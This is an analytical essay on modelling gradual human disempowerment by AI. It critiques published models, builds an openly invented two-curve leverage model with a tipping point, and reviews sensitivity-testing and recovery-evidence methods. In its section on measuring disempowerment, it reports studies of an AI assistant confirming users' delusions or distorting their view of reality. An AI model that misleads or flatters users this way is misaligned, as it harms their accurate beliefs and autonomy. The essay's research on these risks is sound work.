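Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes much the same complaint about gradual disempowerment as Jahoda made about World3. Jedlička objects that feedback only makes the danger worse in the scenarios by Kulveit and colleagues and by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes smaller AI harms accumulating until society breaks down. In these scenarios, the public watches its own decline without organising against it, and every country follows roughly the same path.

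Jedlička points out that English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines from 1830. Hollywood writers bargained over AI in 2023. The people whose jobs AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Countries also differ in their laws and labour protections, so a loss of influence in one need not spread to all. Even the expectation of very powerful AI might provoke a reaction strong enough to change how companies develop it.

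These examples show that people resist, but they do not show that resistance succeeds. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to prevent a revolution. The critique also does not provide a way to calculate when resistance would be strong enough to succeed. Its author allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for years before unrest interrupted them.

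The objection still applies to the formal models. In Sahoo's equation, public outrage only increases delegation, though people might be outraged about the delegation itself. In the equations of Park and colleagues, people delegate less only when they are sufficiently more capable than the AI, never because they notice they are losing their skills. Leaving out this reaction amounts to setting its effect to zero, which Forrester would have called the one value known to be wrong.

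Including people's reaction to a loss of influence would require at least two soft numbers, one for how strongly they react and one for how long they take to notice the loss. Surveys on AI could help estimate the first. The second is harder to estimate because people may get much of their information from the AI systems they are losing influence to. With so little evidence, a modeller can at least draw two defensible curves for the reaction and check whether people keep their influence under both.

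## Testing a soft variable in a disempowerment model

Published models of disempowerment mostly use a single guess for each unmeasured effect, so readers can't tell how much the outcome depends on that guess. A small model that uses two rival guesses for the same effect illustrates the problem. The model and all its numbers are invented.

### Two curves with the same past

Let L be human leverage, the degree to which people can still steer the economy, the state and culture, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each year people regain part of the influence they lack and lose part of what they have:

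next year's L = L + 0.2 × m(L) × (1 − L) − d × L

The loss rate d represents decisions and jobs passing to AI. The soft variable is m(L), people's ability to rebuild their influence when L of it remains. On curve A, m is always 1. On curve B, m is 1 when L is 0.8 or more, falls in a straight line to 0 at L = 0.4, and stays at 0 below that. Curve B would be right if people who lose influence also lose the skills, unions and courts they need to win it back.

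With d = 0.05, L stays at 0.8 under both curves, because it gains and loses 0.04 a year. Data from years when L was 0.8 or higher cannot distinguish the curves, which are identical in that range. A statistician would find no sign in these data that m depends on L, and might drop the effect from the model. Mass and Senge, in *Alternative Tests for the Selection of Model Variables*, warn against dropping a variable on these grounds. They argue that statistical tests of a variable show how useful the data are, and that only tests of the model's behaviour show whether the variable matters.

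Suppose that AI then spreads and d doubles to 0.10:

| Years after the change | L on curve A | L on curve B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.732 | 0.727 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.689 | 0.651 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.670 | 0.549 | 0.121 |
| 15 | 0.667 | 0.423 | 0.244 |
| 20 | 0.667 | 0.254 | 0.413 |

Leverage settles near 0.67 on curve A but falls towards zero on curve B, because B has a tipping point. On B, leverage cannot settle above zero when d is above about 0.0675. Even when d is 0.05, it settles at 0.8 if it starts above 0.5 but falls to zero if it starts below.

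Measurement error would hide the difference between the curves for years. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 0.03 on this scale, so a measure that precise would miss the gap after two years and barely detect it after five. Any measure of leverage would probably be cruder. If its typical error were 0.05, a single reading would not clearly separate the curves until about year nine, when the gap reaches 0.10. Researchers would also have to estimate d from the same readings, and curve A with a loss rate of 0.115 stays within 0.015 of curve B for the first five years, although it levels off at 0.63.

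A modeller who has only the early readings can still test the guess in several ways, starting with what the variable means.

### Say what the variable measures

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also puts effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but calls this "conceptual shorthand". The scale does not specify how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest. The paper also distinguishes low influence from permanent disempowerment, in which people also have no realistic means of restoring it. In the two-curve model, L represents influence and m represents the means of restoring it, so each needs its own measurement.

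For a single government agency, L could be the share of AI-supported decisions that staff or courts can overturn within a month. To measure m, the agency could switch the AI off and record how quickly staff take the work back. Nobody has a comparable definition for a whole society, and a modeller who can't offer one should say so before drawing any curve.

World3's pollution index was not tied to a named measurement. The 1972 team had mercury, lead and pesticides in mind, but a scenario table that the Club of Rome published fifty years later describes the pollution collapse in BAU2 as an approximation of climate change. If the index had been tied to a named measurement, it would have been obvious that applying it to climate change is a new claim and needs its own damage curves.

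### Redraw the shape as well as the height

Suppose a modeller guesses curve A, sets d to 0.10, and tests the guess by moving the whole curve up or down by 20 percent. L settles between 0.62 and 0.71, so the result looks robust. The collapse appears only when the curve changes shape. The million-run test of World3 also moved each table as a whole, so it could have missed a collapse, or an escape from one, that depended on where a curve bends. More runs don't solve this problem. Inman and colleagues note that even their 192,000 runs of a biofuel model do not cover the uncertainty from the model itself.

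Ecologists call this problem structural sensitivity. Wyse, Martignoni and colleagues (2022), in *Structural sensitivity in the functional responses of predator-prey models*, compared three formulas for how much a predator eats as prey becomes more plentiful. All three fit data equally well. In one model, predators and prey coexist steadily until the environment can support a prey density of 5.6, 12.1 or 26.4, depending on the formula, and beyond that their numbers can swing widely. The part of the curve near the level where the populations settle mattered most. By analogy, researchers should study m between about 0.6 and 0.8 before they argue about values near zero. *Identifying the sources of structural sensitivity in partially specified biological models* adds that a model can be robust to changes in its parameters and still be sensitive to the exact form of a function.

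A modeller can have a computer redraw the curves. In *Investigating an automated method for the sensitivity analysis of functions*, Eker, Slinger and Yucel tested John Hearne's method, which multiplies a table function by a triangular function. The triangular function equals 1 at both ends of the table and differs from 1 most at a single point in between. A computer then searches for the smallest distortion that produces a specified outcome. In a simple epidemic model, lowering the infection curve by about 41 percent at its low end was enough to prevent the outbreak.

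Applied to curve A with d = 0.10, the method shows that L falls to 0.5 only if m is 0.5 or less at that point. Experts can discuss whether people who have lost half their influence might also have lost half their ability to rebuild it, which is easier than judging a whole curve. But Hearne's triangle keeps m at 1 when L is zero, so the search cannot find a complete collapse. Eker and colleagues extended the method to let the end points move, and curve B shows why that is necessary.

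In World3, a search of this kind would probably have drawn attention to the soil-fertility curve as well as the more disputed lifespan curve.

### Add the response that opposes the trend

The two-curve model has no public that notices its loss of influence and objects. We can add one by having society reduce d by 0.4 × (0.8 − L), though never below zero, using the value of L from some years earlier. The delay then matters as much as the shape of the curve. With a delay of five years, L on curve B drops to about 0.62 and then swings around 0.71, with each swing smaller than the last. With a delay of fifteen years, L is already below 0.4 when society begins to react, and people can no longer rebuild anything.

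Slower AI progress would also work against the trend. Jedlička observes that gradual scenarios share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled, d might stop rising before it reached the tipping point.

AI could even add to people's influence. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The users consistently linked sustained use to gains in their agency, and these perceived gains often outweighed their worries about accuracy. If the gains are real, the model needs another inflow. If they are only perceived, people may notice a loss of influence very late, so the model needs a longer delay. The study covers only what users perceive, so it can't show which is true, but a modeller can run both cases.

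The World3 team could have done the same with political reactions to pollution, using two or three different delays. They could then have used Jahoda's complaint to test the model instead of leaving it as a difference of opinion.

### Compare it with a simpler model

A good match with past data means little if a simpler model matches them too. In *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws*, Barlas invented an epidemic, so that the true equations were known, and built flawed models of it. In one model, immunity after recovery was wrongly made permanent. With enough tuning of population growth, this model still reproduced the recurring waves and passed the standard comparisons with data. Its flaw appeared when Barlas halved the fertility rate. The time between waves grew from 35 to 60 months in the flawed model but stayed the same in the invented epidemic, where only the upward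 trend weakened.

In the two-curve example, curve A is the simpler rival. Anyone who says that the early readings support curve B has to show that curve A with a slightly higher loss rate fits them worse. No realistic measurement could show that in the first five years.

Thissen found that World3's capital and resource sector drives all the others, so a model of that sector alone might produce much the same rise and fall as the full model. *American Scientist* reports the related complaint that nobody needs elaborate machinery to show that exponential growth must end. A one-sector model would have made it clear how little support the other three sectors added, and it would have been easier to understand. By the demanding standard in Thissen's *Guidelines and Tools for Understanding Dynamic Models*, people understand a model when they can correctly say what it will do under a given assumption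 without running it.

### Look for evidence about recovery

Evidence of how people recover after a setback would help to choose between the curves, but more years of data at L = 0.8 would not. *Forecasting Bifurcations from Large Perturbation Recoveries in Feedback Ecosystems* (D'Souza, Epureanu and Pascual, 2015) describes a way to estimate a tipping point in advance by watching a system recover from large shocks under at least two conditions.

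Suppose shocks push L down to 0.63 in two places, one with d = 0.05 and the other with d = 0.06. On curve B, L recovers at 0.01105 a year in the first and 0.00475 a year in the second. A straight line through these speeds reaches zero at d = 0.0675, the tipping point, which neither place has reached. On curve A, L would recover at about 0.04 a year in both places. The full method repeats the calculation at other levels of L to find the highest loss rate at which the system can still hold steady.

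Outages and cyberattacks that force staff to work without AI could supply such evidence, and so could planned drills. D'Souza and colleagues tested the method on simulated grazing land and shallow lakes, and it works only if the system is close enough to the tipping point for recovery to slow down. On curve B with d = 0.05, a drill that pushed L below 0.5 would cause the collapse it was meant to study. Drills in single offices are safer, but an office may recover more easily than a society because it can hire people from outside. Small disturbances near 0.8 are also safe, but they reveal little because, as *Social tipping points in animal societies* points out, a system can look deceptively stable except close to its tipping point.

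For World3, measurements of how quickly badly polluted soils regain their fertility would have been more relevant to the collapse than data on growth.

### Report only what survives

On both curves, doubling the loss rate reduces leverage, and a society that starts at 0.8 stays there if it keeps d at 0.05. A modeller can report these results, but should not report that leverage settles at 0.67 or that it collapses, because each of those outcomes occurs on only one curve.

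In the example, the numbers after five years differ by less than 6 percent, but the behaviour modes are opposites. This reverses a common defence of such models. Thissen wrote that qualitative insights about behaviour are often more robust than quantitative results, and the World3 team relied on much the same idea. A modeller therefore has to test the behaviour mode as hard as the numbers, and in more than one way. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, insists that no single test can establish validity and that confidence has to come from many kinds of test.

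Under this rule, the *Limits* team could have reported that growth overshoots across a wide range of inputs if technology does not keep improving. It could not have called collapse the most probable outcome of present trends, because that conclusion did not hold in the Sussex group's run with continuous progress.

### What conversations with AI can show

Researchers have begun to measure disempowerment directly, but only in individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write the paper that introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment.

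The study defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated this potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

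Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort a user's view of reality (for example by confirming a delusion), appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 percent of those about software development. Users showed signs of having actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and of having taken actions out of line with their values in 0.018 percent. Sharma and colleagues think these two figures are probably lower bounds, because many people who regret following advice never return to the conversation to say so.

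They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, but the cause could be a change in the models, in the users, or in who chose to give ratings. Users also rated conversations with this potential more favourably than average. This matters for the delay in the public's response, because people are unlikely to resist something they currently like.

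None of these rates can serve as L, because they count events in single conversations and L is a stock. A modeller would have to guess how much influence each event removes and how quickly people recover. The study also leaves out much of gradual disempowerment. It counts the loss of a skill only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. For example, an assistant could give everyone accurate advice that respects their values while employers and governments stopped needing people. L would then fall even though the measured rate stayed at zero.

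Later work comes a little closer to the question of who decides. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. A Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations, but set the direction themselves in nearly three-quarters. Depending on which figure a modeller used, the study could support a claim that people are losing leverage or that they have kept it. The results are also sensitive to how researchers word the questions that Claude answers about each conversation. Errors are hard to catch because the researchers cannot read the conversations, and a larger sample would not remove them.

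### If the data come too late

The obvious objection to this testing is that it takes time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may shrink so subtly that nobody notices before people have ceded their authority. It reports that Kulveit and colleagues list finding the thresholds as a research priority.

On curve B, cutting d from 0.10 back to 0.05 restores leverage only if society makes the cut by year 12. In year 13, L is below 0.5 and the same cut fails. A weaker cut, to 0.06, must come by year 10. If a single reading can't separate the curves until about year 9, a society that waits for clear data has one to three years, depending on the size of the cut, to agree on a policy and carry it out.

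A model can still help by comparing policies on both curves. Acting early is unnecessary on curve A but prevents a permanent loss on curve B. Suppose early action would make people worse off by C, and the permanent loss would make them worse off by H. Acting early is then worthwhile on average if the probability of curve B is greater than C / H. If C is a fiftieth of H, the probability must be above 2 percent. This probability is itself a soft number, but people only have to judge whether it is above the threshold.

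This argument justifies cheap precautions much better than expensive ones. It is also easy to abuse, because anyone can draw a curve that ends in disaster, so the curve has to be defensible and the comparison has to include the possibility that a precaution does harm. If AI really does give people more agency, as the users Beacock and colleagues studied believe, restricting it would reduce their agency. Keeping enough staff who can do the work without AI and running regular drills carry little of that risk, and the drills would also produce the evidence about recovery that modellers lack.
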